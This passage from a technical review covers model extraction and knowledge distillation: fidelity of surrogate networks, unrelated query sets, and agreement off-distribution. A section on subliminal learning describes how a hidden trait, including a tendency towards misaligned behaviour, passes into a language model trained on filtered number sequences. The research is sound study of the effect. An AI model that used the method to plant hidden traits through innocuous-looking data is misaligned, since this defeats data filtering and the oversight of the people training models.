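If the queries do not belong to any of the classes, they have no true labels, and the surrogate can learn the task only through the original. Nayak and Mopuri (2020), in *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, tested this with random noise, computer-generated images and photographs of unrelated things, for originals trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They found such sets surprisingly effective if they were balanced, meaning that the original assigned about the same number of images to each class. Balance matters because an original may classify nearly all noise as "frog", and its answers would then give the surrogate little information about the boundary between trucks and cars. *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?* (2024) likewise used the original's predictions to select up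 to 50,000 substitute images.

*The Augmented Image Prior* (Asano, 2021) trained surrogates using a single picture. The queries were heavily altered patches of that picture, and each surrogate started from random weights and learned to match the original's probabilities for them. The surrogates reached 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 74% on CIFAR-100 and 69% on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, although the picture contained almost none of those classes. The same approach gave 84% on spoken commands and 51% on a video dataset with 400 kinds of action.

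The sample-size bound does not imply any of this, because the test photographs come from a different distribution than the patches. A plausible explanation is that a network recognises objects by edges, textures and colours that also occur in the patches. Its soft labels show how strongly each of these features counts towards each class, and a surrogate with a similar architecture combines the features in a similar way on real photographs.

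Shafran and colleagues compared several kinds of unrelated queries on CIFAR-10, with 50,000 queries in most cases. Images of uniformly random pixels did much worse than photographs from other datasets. They estimate that only about one random image in ten million falls among the inputs the original was trained for, so a set of 50,000 would almost certainly include none. A generator that learned to produce images on which the surrogate and the original disagreed did well, but it needed 20 million queries, and its success drops sharply with fewer. Unrelated images also helped less when the surrogate had more of the original's training images. They improved a surrogate that had 1% of those images by up to 50%, and one that had half of them by at most 1.4%.

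The same study explains when unrelated queries fail. Suppose the original's boundary is a straight line through the origin, and only its middle part matters for the task. If the line stays straight on both sides, queries anywhere reveal its slope. If the boundary bends outside the middle part, queries outside it mostly reveal the bends. Describing the whole boundary takes one number if it is straight, five if it has one bend on each side, and nine if it has two on each side.

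To test this on real models, Shafran and colleagues altered the originals to give consistent but false answers whenever their confidence was low, which happens mostly on unfamiliar inputs. The unrelated queries then lost most of their value, and some surrogates did worse than surrogates trained only on the few real images. The effect was weaker in the language task when the queries were real sentences or real words in random order, which resemble the original's training text. Coverage therefore depends on the original as well as the queries, because unrelated inputs are useful only if the original treats them by the same rules as the inputs that matter.

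### Surrogates larger than the original

A surrogate with many more weights than the original does not necessarily need more queries, even though the bound grows with the number of candidates. *Neural Networks and Polynomial Regression. Demystifying the Overparametrization Phenomena* (2020) proves that if a surrogate of the same depth exactly reproduces the original's numerical outputs on enough random inputs from a suitable distribution, its error on new inputs from that distribution is arbitrarily small, regardless of its width or how it was trained.

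Extra width can even be necessary for training to succeed. A surrogate the same size as the original can in principle match it perfectly, but gradient descent often gets stuck before it finds that solution. *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023) copied small artificial networks, one of which had hidden layers of four and two units. In ten runs, surrogates of that size never brought the loss below 0.01. Surrogates with hidden layers eight times as wide had a loss below 10⁻¹⁰ after redundant units were removed, and the resulting networks matched the original except for one or two extra units.

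Training a surrogate on a model's answers can fail when the queries don't determine enough of the model's weights. *Expand-and-Cluster* recovered originals with up to 256 hidden units from 60,000 MNIST images, but the same method failed with 512 units in *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries* (2025). The paper's explanation is that 60,000 queries are too few to determine 407,000 weights, so the surrogates overfit. Many pixels at the edge of MNIST images are always or almost always black, and the answers contain hardly any information about the weights attached to them. The queries can therefore be too few even if each answer consists of ten scores, which would give 600,000 numbers to fit.

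With more queries, training on the original's answers can also give a less accurate surrogate than training on true labels. On CIFAR-5m, the set of five million small images, Lanzillotta and colleagues trained surrogates with about 77 times as many weights as the original. Once these surrogates had about 70% as many training images as the original, true labels gave better results than the original's answers. When trained on the original's answers to more images than it had learned from, surrogates of every size ended only slightly more accurate than the original, although the larger ones could do better with true labels. The surrogates had evidently learned to imitate the original, including some of its errors, but their fidelity in these experiments always stayed below 100%.

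## How closely a surrogate can match its original

A surrogate may repeat some of its original's errors without having learned them from that original, because independently trained models also share many errors. One way to test this is to check whether a surrogate of a different original repeats the same errors.

### Surrogates of two different originals

In the control from the first section, Stanton and colleagues compare an original, A, with two surrogates, one trained on A's answers and the other trained in the same way on the answers of an independent original, B. Suppose the surrogate trained on A's answers agrees with A on 85% of new images, and the one trained on B's answers agrees with A on 83%. Only about two percentage points of the 85% would then come from training on A's answers in particular.

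On CIFAR-100, B's surrogate often agreed with A nearly as well as A's own surrogate, even though it was never trained on A's outputs. Most of the agreement in these experiments therefore came from what all the networks shared, such as the training photographs and the training procedure.

Somepalli and colleagues found more evidence of imitation. They compared each surrogate with an ordinary network that had the same architecture and starting weights but learned from the true labels. On planes through three training images, the surrogate's predictions matched the original's more often than the ordinary network's did, for almost every combination of architectures.

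The two findings are compatible because the studies used different controls. Soft labels from any good original would contain much of the same information about which classes are similar. Learning this information could make a surrogate more like well-trained networks in general, which would raise Somepalli and colleagues' scores even if the surrogate did not imitate its particular original. They also tested points between images, where independent networks differ more and imitation is therefore easier to detect. Scoring B's surrogate against A on the same planes would separate these possibilities.

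### Near-perfect copies of a digit classifier

Stanton and colleagues did produce one surrogate that clearly imitated its original. They trained a small network, LeNet-5, on only 200 MNIST digits, and it reached 84% to 86% accuracy. They then used the full set of 60,000 training digits as queries, along with up to 697,932 images from a larger collection of handwritten characters. With enough queries, a surrogate of the same design agreed with the original on over 99% of test digits. Since the original was wrong on about 15% of them, the surrogate must have given the same wrong label for more than nine in ten of those errors.

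Fidelity was much lower on harder tasks. The originals in the table are single networks or ensembles, which average the class probabilities of several networks.

| Task | Original | Surrogate | Fidelity on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | LeNet-5 | over 99% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 | ResNet-56 | below 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | five ResNet-56s | ResNet-56 | 86% at best |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | 85.5% |
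| Film reviews, positive or negative | recurrent network | recurrent network | 86.5% |

The film-review figure is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because two networks with these accuracies would agree on about 68% of reviews even if their errors were independent.

Doubling the surrogate's depth raised fidelity by only two to three points, so its size is not the main obstacle. Larger ensembles were easier to match than single networks. Stanton and colleagues suggest that averaging smooths the probabilities of unlikely classes. Averaging may also cancel the quirks of individual networks and leave mostly what any network would learn, which would fit their control result.

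Randomness in training also limits fidelity. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, cite it as the reason Jagielski and colleagues' surrogates reached at most 93.4% fidelity, even when trained with the original's data and settings.

### Too little information or failed optimisation

A surrogate can have low fidelity on new inputs for two reasons. The queries may contain too little information, so that many functions match the original on all of them but differ elsewhere, as with Baltz and colleagues' conflicting surrogates. Or the optimisation may fail, so that the surrogate does not match the original even on the queries. Measuring agreement on the queries helps distinguish these causes.

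Stanton and colleagues first tried to give the surrogate more information about the original by adding inputs to the queries. The original was an ensemble of five ResNet-56s. Adding blends of two images (mixup) worked best, but raised fidelity only from 84.5% to 86%. Adding random noise or photographs of house numbers lowered fidelity.

The choice of queries might also limit fidelity, since an original makes few errors on its own training images. To test this, Stanton and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 training images in half and trained the originals on one half. Surrogates trained on the originals' answers to the unseen half had higher fidelity but lower accuracy than surrogates trained on their answers to the half they had already seen. Using both halves worked best, but fidelity still did not rise above about 85%.

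With only the usual crops and mirror images, a ResNet-56 surrogate matched its original almost perfectly on the queries. Adding 50,000 artificial images reduced the match to 95%. Combining rotations, vertical flips and colour changes reduced it to 60%, but this combination gave higher fidelity on new images than some query sets that the surrogate had matched more closely. More varied queries thus provide more information about the original but are harder to fit.

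Stanton and colleagues conclude that optimisation is the root cause of the disagreement, but their ResNet-56 results suggest that missing information matters too. With the artificial images, the surrogate disagreed with the original on 5% of the queries but on more than 20% of new images, so failure to fit the queries cannot explain most of the disagreement.

The evidence for failed optimisation is much stronger for a smaller network, a ResNet-20 copying another ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100. After 300 passes through the data, the surrogate agreed with the original on only 78.95% of its training inputs. After 5,000 passes, agreement was 83.3%, and the last 4,000 passes had added only two points. Switching from SGD to Adam lowered agreement. Agreement on new images was about 77%, almost as high as on the training inputs, so missing information can explain little of the disagreement.

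### Starting near the original's final weights

In the ResNet-20 experiment, a perfect solution certainly existed, because the surrogate could have had the original's own weights. Stanton and colleagues tested whether training would find it from a starting point between those weights and random ones:

starting weights = λ × (original's final weights) + (1 − λ) × (random weights).

The researchers first replaced batch normalisation, a common network component, because the running averages it stores from training can make two networks with identical weights give different answers.

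When training started 25% of the way or less to the original's final weights (λ ≤ 0.25), it settled on a poor solution that often disagreed with the original. When it started 37.5% of the way (λ = 0.375), the loss fell to its optimum and agreement rose to nearly 100%. The architecture and the queries were therefore adequate for a close match on the training inputs, but training did not find one from a more distant start. Because this method requires the original's weights, it is not a practical way to copy a model from its answers alone.

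Starting surrogates from the original's initial weights did not increase their agreement with it. Over ten trials, these surrogates agreed with the original on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% for surrogates that started from other random weights. Their internal representations were slightly more like the original's, but their accuracy and class probabilities were no closer to the original's. Presumably, the original's weights had changed so much during training that their initial values were no longer useful for predicting their final ones.

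### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Results on language models seem to contradict this. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a surrogate acquires a trait of its original from data unrelated to the trait. They found it between models with a common base, but not between independently initialised ones.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Experimenters give the original model a hidden instruction to love cats and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They filter out every answer that contains anything other than numbers and separators. They then train a copy of the base model further (fine-tuning) on the remaining sequences, without the instruction, and ask it for its favourite animal. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight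 Models* (2026) describes the control, which is a second surrogate trained on data from a model without the trait. Other experiments use code or reasoning instead of numbers, and a tendency towards misaligned behaviour instead of the love of an animal.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a surrogate based on the language model Qwen2.5-7B chose "cat" in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 2.9% for the control. The queries contained nothing about animals, so the sample-size bound from the previous section gives no reason to expect this result.

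Cloud and colleagues explain it with a theorem about an original and a surrogate that start from the same weights. Suppose that training on some task changes the original's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix of slopes that describes how the outputs for an unrelated query change with the weights. The original's outputs for that query change by about JΔ. If the surrogate is still at the common start and takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared gap between the outputs, its weights change by

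step = η Jᵀ(JΔ),

and therefore

Δ · step = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

The surrogate's step never points away from Δ, whatever the query was. If Δ was a small gradient step on the original's task, a small surrogate step also reduces the loss on that task or leaves it unchanged.

A linear model with the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows why the common start matters. Both models start at (0, 0), and training on the task takes the original to (1, 1). The surrogate is then trained to match the original's score of 1 on a single query, (1, 0). This takes the surrogate to (1, 0) and raises its score on the task input (1, 1) from 0 to 1, halfway to the original's score of 2. A surrogate that starts at (3, −3) also gives the task input a score of 0, but matching the query takes it to (1, −3), and its score on the task input falls to −2. If it started at (−3, 3), that score would rise to 4. When the starting points differ,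 the surrogate's step mostly corrects the difference between them, and its score on the task input can move in either direction.

The theorem covers one small step, but real training takes many. Li, Ying and colleagues extend the argument by treating the effects of other training examples, and of gradual changes in J, as noise that averages out. This assumption is plausible, but they don't prove it.

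### The digit experiment

A version with handwritten digits is easier to control. The original and the surrogate each have ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The original learns to classify MNIST digits. The surrogate sees only random noise and learns to match the original's extra outputs. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues' surrogate still classified over 50% of test digits correctly, with only three extra outputs. In Li, Ying and colleagues' replication, a surrogate with the same starting weights as the original reached 75.16% accuracy, while one with different starting weights reached 9.52%.

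The second figure is weaker evidence than it appears. The surrogate's training never changes the weights from the hidden layer to the ten digit outputs. If those weights are initialized randomly and independently of the original's, nothing determines which output should respond to a 7, so accuracy must average 10% over many starts, whatever the hidden layer has learned. The experiment shows that a common start makes transfer possible, but the result of this control was almost guaranteed. Stanton and colleagues, by contrast, trained their surrogates on the same outputs that the test measured.

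### Replications and exceptions

Some newer experiments confirm that a surrogate and its original need to share a base model. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), an original with 97.6% accuracy at counting letters wrote answers to unrelated instructions. A surrogate with the same base improved at counting letters after training on such answers, though it remained far below the original. A surrogate from another model family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

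Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found exceptions. They used families of small language models that differ in starting weights, the order of the training text, or the text itself. They trained two of the models themselves because released versions that were supposed to differ in starting weights did not. They then trained the surrogates on number sequences under many settings. The table gives the share of surrogates that assigned the original's favourite animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median increase among those surrogates, in percentage points. Chance alone would rarely put the share above about 6%.

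| Family | What original and surrogate share | Surrogates above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia | starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia | order of the text only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia | neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo | everything (same model) | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo | starting weights only | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo | training text only | 48% | 3.4 |
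| OLMo | neither | 37% | 2.5 |

A common starting point is therefore not strictly necessary. Some transfer occurred even between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. But the effect between different models was small, and the medians overstate it because they exclude every surrogate that did not beat the controls. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it damaged the surrogate's general language ability.

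Transfer was more reliable when surrogates learned from the original's probabilities for every possible next word. It occurred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, but the surrogates probably learned much of it directly from the probabilities for animal names. When Tang and colleagues limited training to the original's ten most likely next words and excluded animal names, transfer within the same model fell sharply. A similar test from a smaller to a larger Pythia model showed almost no transfer.

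A common base does not guarantee transfer either. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the model's weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. Transfer was strongest with a medium-sized correction and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One surrogate named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues found transfer in a small Pythia model after training all its weights, so the effect is not solely due to LoRA, though it may still be fragile in practice.

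### Whether closeness in weights explains both results

Starting from the original's initial weights did not help Stanton and colleagues' surrogates, whereas sharing a base model helps subliminal learning greatly. How far a surrogate starts from the original's final weights can explain much of this difference. Stanton and colleagues' original started with random weights, which changed a great deal over 200 passes through the data. In the language-model experiments, the shared starting point is a fully trained model, and training it to have a favourite animal presumably changes its weights only slightly. A surrogate that starts from the same base is then already close to its original, like the ResNet-20s that started 37.5% of the way to the original's final weights. The subliminal-learning theorem also relies on this closeness, because it assumes that outputs change in proportion to changes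 in the weights.

The digit experiment fits this explanation less well because both networks start from random weights. But its surrogate receives no answers about digits, so even a weak effect of their shared starting weights is noticeable against a baseline of 10%. Stanton and colleagues' surrogates learned directly from the original's answers about photographs, and that training could easily outweigh any such effect.

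Closeness between the models does not fully explain transfer. Tang and colleagues repeated their experiment with versions of Pythia saved at different points in training. With early versions, the originals learned the preference almost perfectly, but transfer was weak even when the surrogate started from the same saved weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that both models need the same internal structures linking the trait to particular patterns of numbers, and that they need a common start only if training on similar data does not produce those structures by itself. In OLMo, sharing the training text helped somewhat more than sharing the starting weights, which suggests that training can produce some of these structures.

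### Fidelity and performance

A surrogate can be more accurate than its original only if it sometimes disagrees with it. When Stanton and colleagues trained one ResNet-56 to copy another, additional queries raised the surrogate's fidelity but lowered its accuracy. When the original was a more accurate ensemble of three networks, additional queries slightly raised both. Among surrogates of ensembles, the one with the highest fidelity was not always the most accurate, but it was always the best calibrated, meaning its probabilities most closely matched how often it was right.

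Lanzillotta and colleagues revised this picture in 2025 using the correlation from the previous section, where larger gains in fidelity went with larger gains in accuracy. However, a surrogate that becomes more accurate tends to agree more with every accurate model, so the correlation does not show that imitating this particular original caused the gain. The control with a different original would help test this too.

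In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) found no positive link between a surrogate language model's performance and its agreement with the original. They trained surrogates with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on the outputs of larger models. This training improved the average performance of the smallest models by up to 10%, but of the 7-billion-parameter models by only about 1.3%. On all six mathematics tests, performance and agreement were negatively correlated, though mostly too weakly to distinguish from zero. The strongest correlation was −0.63, on one set of arithmetic problems. Performance was also nearly unrelated to how closely the surrogate's written reasoning resembled the original's.

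The negative correlation is hard to interpret. By the bound in the previous section, a surrogate's accuracy is close to its fidelity when the original makes few errors, so the two should rise together across surrogates of very different accuracy. Ramesh and colleagues use "performance" to mean the improvement from training on the original's answers when they discuss the effect of model size. If it means the same here, the result may partly reflect models that already agreed with the original and had little left to gain.

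The original's outputs mattered. When a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned from one with 3 billion, adding strong random noise to the larger model's scores reduced the smaller model's performance in mathematics from 55.87% to 5.85%.

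## Agreement on inputs unlike those sampled

High fidelity on test images does not guarantee high fidelity elsewhere. Jagielski and colleagues tested this by training surrogates repeatedly on one original's answers about Fashion-MNIST, the set of small clothing pictures. Accuracy on test images was about 90%. In one condition, the surrogates used the original's random seeds for both the starting weights and the order of the examples, so only tiny variations in a graphics processor's arithmetic could make them differ. In the other conditions, one or both seeds changed. The table gives average agreement over ten runs per condition. (The paper describes these figures both as agreement among the runs and as fidelity to the original.)

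| Inputs | Both seeds fixed | Only the order fixed | Only the starting weights fixed | Neither fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Adversarially perturbed test images | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Random pixels | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

On test images, arithmetic variations alone produced 6.3% disagreement, and changing both seeds raised it only to 6.6%. Fixing just one seed did not raise agreement on any of the three kinds of input. The surrogates agreed most easily on the most typical images of each class.

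On perturbed images, surrogates with different seeds disagreed five times as often as on ordinary test images. They all had the same queries, answers, architecture and training procedure, so the disagreement must come from chance, as the third view predicts. But the 67.1% agreement is probably lower than on most other images at the same distance from the data, because Jagielski and colleagues used the original model to compute perturbations meant to change its answer. They let each pixel change by up to a tenth of its range.

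### Random pixels

The 60.2% on random pixels is harder to interpret. Every pair of surrogates might disagree on about 40% of the noise images, or each surrogate might give all the noise images a single label, which differs between some surrogates. For example, if eight of ten surrogates labeled every noise image a bag and the other two labeled every one a shirt, 29 of the 45 pairs would agree on every image and 16 on none, for an average of 64%. Ten thousand noise images would then provide no more information about the boundaries than one.

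This is a realistic possibility, because any smooth function gives nearly the same output on different random images. For example, if the 3,072 numbers in an image of CIFAR-10 size are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the image's average brightness has a standard deviation of only 0.005, so about 19 in 20 such images have an average brightness between 0.49 and 0.51.

Somepalli and colleagues prove a general version. Let f be a network output between 0 and 1, for images made up of n numbers between 0 and 1, and suppose that for all images x and y

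|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ (L/√n) × |x − y|.

A black image and a white one are √n apart, so L is the most that the output can change between them. Let m be the median output over random images. The output for a random image then lies within t of m with probability at least

1 − (L/(πt√n)) × exp(−πnt²/L²).

(The paper has 2π in the exponent, but the Gaussian tail bound used in the proof gives π.) For images of CIFAR-10 size and L = 5, at least 99.4% of random images give an output within 0.1 of the median.

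The proof starts from the images whose output is at most m, which fill at least half of the space. In a cube of many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any set that fills half of it. Almost every random image therefore has a near neighbour with an output of at most m, and smoothness prevents its own output from being much higher. The same argument, applied to the images whose output is at least m, shows that the output can't be much lower either.

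However, the smoothness condition has to hold everywhere, and the outputs of trained networks change steeply near photographs. Paiton and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified nearly all CIFAR-10 photographs after a change of length 0.25. If the probability of the correct class drops by 0.5 over that distance, L must be at least 2 × √3072, or about 111. The lower bound on the probability is then negative, so it guarantees nothing. The lemma makes constant answers to noise plausible, but it does not prove that real networks give them.

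On planes through random-pixel images, Somepalli and colleagues found that a DenseNet classified every point as "bird", while a vision transformer classified points as "frog" or "automobile". The networks also assigned photographs with shuffled pixels to only a few classes. Agreement on noise may therefore mostly measure whether networks share the same default labels. Counting how often each surrogate assigned each label would show whether this explains the 60.2% agreement that Jagielski and colleagues reported.

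### Inputs built to separate two models

Instead of drawing inputs at random, one can search for inputs on which two models disagree. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, started from random noise and gradually changed the image until model A saw one class in it and model B saw another. For classes a and b, they maximised the smallest of four numbers:

A's probability for a, 1 − A's probability for b, B's probability for b, 1 − B's probability for a.

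The models gave a separate probability for each class, so they could detect several classes in an image or none. If A gives a 7 a probability of 0.9 and a 3 a probability of 0.05, while B gives the 7 a probability of 0.1 and the 3 a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.8. Golan and colleagues called an image controversial if it scored at least 0.75. Such an image can't exist if both models assign the same regions of the input space to the two classes, so finding one proves that their boundaries differ.

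They compared nine models trained on MNIST, which gives 36 pairs, and tried all 90 ordered combinations of two digits for each pair. The search failed for some combinations, but every pair of models yielded at least 20 controversial images. The result was the same for seven models trained on CIFAR-10, which gives 21 pairs. In one of these pairs, both models were wide ResNets trained on the same photographs, but one had learned how likely an image is as well as how to label it, and it also adjusted its internal representation of each image before answering. Similar architectures and data therefore do not ensure similar boundaries far from the photographs.

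When both models were ordinary classifiers, the controversial images usually looked meaningless to people, although each model assigned them to a different class. Adding a wide range of non-digit images to one digit classifier's training did not prevent this. Models that had learned the distribution of images in each class did better. When Golan and colleagues compared one of these models with an ordinary digit classifier, the image was almost always a readable digit of the class that the distribution-learning model had detected.

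Golan and colleagues also asked people to rate how likely each class was to be present in an image. Thirty people judged 720 controversial digit images and 100 ordinary ones, and 60 people judged controversial and ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Over the whole digit set, a model that had learned a separate image distribution for each digit best predicted people's ratings. On ordinary digits alone, the ordinary classifiers predicted the ratings better. The model that best matches people therefore depends on the inputs, as does agreement between two models.

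These experiments can't show how common such disagreement is, because the search was designed to find only failures. They also used a single trained copy of each model, so part of the difference between two designs may come from their seeds. Jagielski and colleagues' results on perturbed images suggest that seeds alone would produce many controversial images.

### Images that only one model recognises

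Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used only one model to construct each image in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They measured the model's internal response to a photograph at a chosen layer, then changed a noise image until it produced almost the same response. They call the resulting image a model metamer. Later layers receive only that layer's output, so the model should give the metamer the same label as the photograph. They kept a metamer only if the two responses matched far better than those to two random photographs and the model gave it the photograph's label.

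People sorted the metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would give 6.25% accuracy. For all ten ordinary image models in the first two experiments, people's accuracy fell as the matched layer got deeper, and was close to chance at the deepest layers. Many metamers from the last layers looked like noise. Models trained without labels gave similar results, as did two models that recognise spoken words.

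Feather and colleagues showed the metamers of an ordinary ResNet-50 to 28 other image models, which generally did not recognise those from the late layers either. A network must ignore some differences between images, such as lighting, to do its task. If all networks ignored the same differences, they would recognise each other's metamers, so each network evidently also ignores many differences that others respond to.

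*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* found that ordinary ResNets of different depths share many invariances on CIFAR-10. This seems to conflict with Feather and colleagues' result, but they averaged over models with different architectures and training, whereas the ResNets belong to one family. Together, the findings suggest that the learning method determines some of a network's invariances, though neither isolates the effect of the seed.

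Adversarial training made a model's metamers easier to recognise, both for people and for other models. Training with random changes of the same size did not make them easier for people to recognise. Feather and colleagues conclude that adversarial training removes some of the invariances peculiar to one network, which agrees with Klabunde and colleagues' results on artificial images. But across 25 adversarially trained models, the more robust models did not reliably produce metamers that people recognised better (the correlation was 0.31, statistically indistinguishable from zero).

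### Moderate changes to familiar inputs

Users are more likely to submit a blurred or tilted photograph than a metamer. Somepalli and colleagues measured agreement between networks that differed only in their seeds, on CIFAR-10 test images and on altered copies. The alterations included rotation, cropping, blur and changes of colour or contrast.

| Architecture | Agreement on test images | Agreement on altered copies |
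|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-30 | 96.2% | 84.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 84.0% |
| Vision transformer | 86.9% | 78.4% |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.6% | 69.9% |

Agreement fell by between 8 and 13 points, but the architectures kept their order. This regularity extends to much larger comparisons. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, examined hundreds of independently trained networks on more than 20 changes of input. For each pair of networks, they compared agreement on familiar test data with agreement on the changed data. They first applied Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. For many changes, the pairs then lay almost exactly on a straight line:

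Φ⁻¹(agreement on changed inputs) = a × Φ⁻¹(agreement on familiar inputs) + b.

For CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog, a is 0.870 and b is −0.239. If two networks agree on 90% of ordinary photographs, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28 and the formula gives 0.88, which converts back to a predicted agreement of 81% on foggy photographs. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for the other changes. R² measures how well a line fits, with 1 for a perfect fit.

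| Changed inputs | R² for agreement | R² for accuracy | Agreement expected for a pair that agreed on 90% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, a new collection of photographs | 0.997 | 0.999 | 81% |
| CIFAR-10.2, another new collection | 0.996 | 0.999 | 80% |
| ImageNetV2, a new collection | 0.993 | 0.997 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.996 | 0.995 | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.974 | 0.974 | 76% |
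| Satellite images | 0.995 | 0.998 | 86% |
| Pictures from wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 0.738 | no reliable line |
| Images of cancer tissue | 0.226 | 0.263 | no reliable line |

Agreement still falls when the inputs change, but for the first six changes it falls by a predictable amount. The line for agreement was nearly the same as the line for accuracy. Measuring agreement requires no correct labels, so one can fit the line on unlabelled data and use it to estimate accuracy on the changed inputs. Where the lines fitted well, these estimates were usually within about two percentage points of the true accuracy. On CIFAR-10.2, however, the average error was 3.9 points.

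Pairs of models with different architectures lay on the same line as pairs with the same architecture. This counts against the prediction that models from the same method keep agreeing outside the sampled region while models from different methods diverge. Different architectures may agree less at first, but a moderate change in the inputs does not appear to separate them further. The learning method still matters in another way, because the lines for accuracy and agreement did not coincide for logistic regression, random forests and other models that are not neural networks.

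No theorem explains the pattern, and Eaton and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify when models will agree. The pattern failed on the tissue images, where networks with equal accuracy on familiar images differed widely in accuracy on the changed ones. This is another case of underspecification. The failure can be detected without labels, because agreement between networks also stops following the line. Even on the tissue images, Baek and colleagues' more elaborate estimate of accuracy was off by only about five points on average.

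Researchers can also partly predict which inputs will cause disagreement. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) trained a predictor on ImageNet to estimate how much different models' internal representations of an image disagree. Without retraining, its estimates correlated with measured disagreement on other datasets. The correlation was 0.726 when weak random noise was added to the images, but fell to 0.394 at the strongest of five noise levels. So as inputs become less familiar, both the amount of disagreement and the inputs that cause it change.

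### Drift towards a constant

Networks may become more alike in one respect far from the training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that a network's outputs often drift towards a constant, the best prediction that ignores the input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, this constant gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data. Kang and colleagues trained image and text models on eight datasets and measured how unfamiliar each test set was by how easily a small classifier could tell it from the training data. The outputs came closer to the constant as the inputs became more unfamiliar.

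Kang and colleagues explain this by the network's weights and biases. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds fixed numbers, the biases. Training aligns the main directions of the weight matrices with the representations of familiar inputs. An unfamiliar input aligns less well with these directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer and the biases largely determine the output. Kang and colleagues measured this shrinkage in the later layers of digit and photograph classifiers. They also calculated the output that the biases alone would produce, and it was close to the class shares.

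However, two networks can give similar probabilities and still choose different labels. If ten classes are equally common in the training data, the constant gives each class 10%, a tie that lies on the decision boundary. Suppose one network gives "frog" 10.5% and another gives "bird" 10.5%, with the rest spread evenly. Their labels differ, although no probability differs by more than 0.6 percentage points. If 60% of the training examples belonged to one class, both networks would always choose that class, but only because they ignore the input. Whether agreement rises or falls far from the data can therefore depend on how common each class was in training. The default answers that Somepalli and colleagues observed could be small departures from a tie between classes.

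The training objective also affects agreement. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for any fixed label is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so declining is the best constant choice. On increasingly noisy photographs of cars, the network declined more and more often, an option that an ordinary classifier lacks. Two networks trained this way could therefore agree usefully on inputs far from the data, because both would decline to answer.

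Kang and colleagues do not know exactly when the drift occurs, and they found that it does not occur on adversarial inputs. Golan and colleagues' controversial images fit this exception, since a search that rewards high probabilities will find inputs to which the network still responds strongly. The theory behind the drift is also limited. For a simplified type of network, Kang and colleagues prove that the final bias depends only on the training examples nearest the boundary. That bias matches the best constant only if each class makes up about the same share of those examples as of the whole training set.

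### Simple surrogates outside their training range

A simple surrogate can fail for another reason: it may be unable to represent the original outside a limited range. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict a number. For an original f and a linear surrogate g, the fidelity score is

λ = 1 − (average of (f(x) − g(x))²) / (variance of f(x)).

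λ is 1 if the surrogate reproduces the network exactly and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the network's average output. For a network trained on y = x·sin(x) between −4 and 4, λ was −0.01. The curve is symmetrical about x = 0, so the best straight line through it is flat.

In the main experiment, Eshbaugh trained the network to predict Californian house prices using only the middle 80% of the income range, then tested the network and its surrogate separately on the lowest and highest 10%. The table shows root mean squared errors against the true prices.

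| Income range | λ | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

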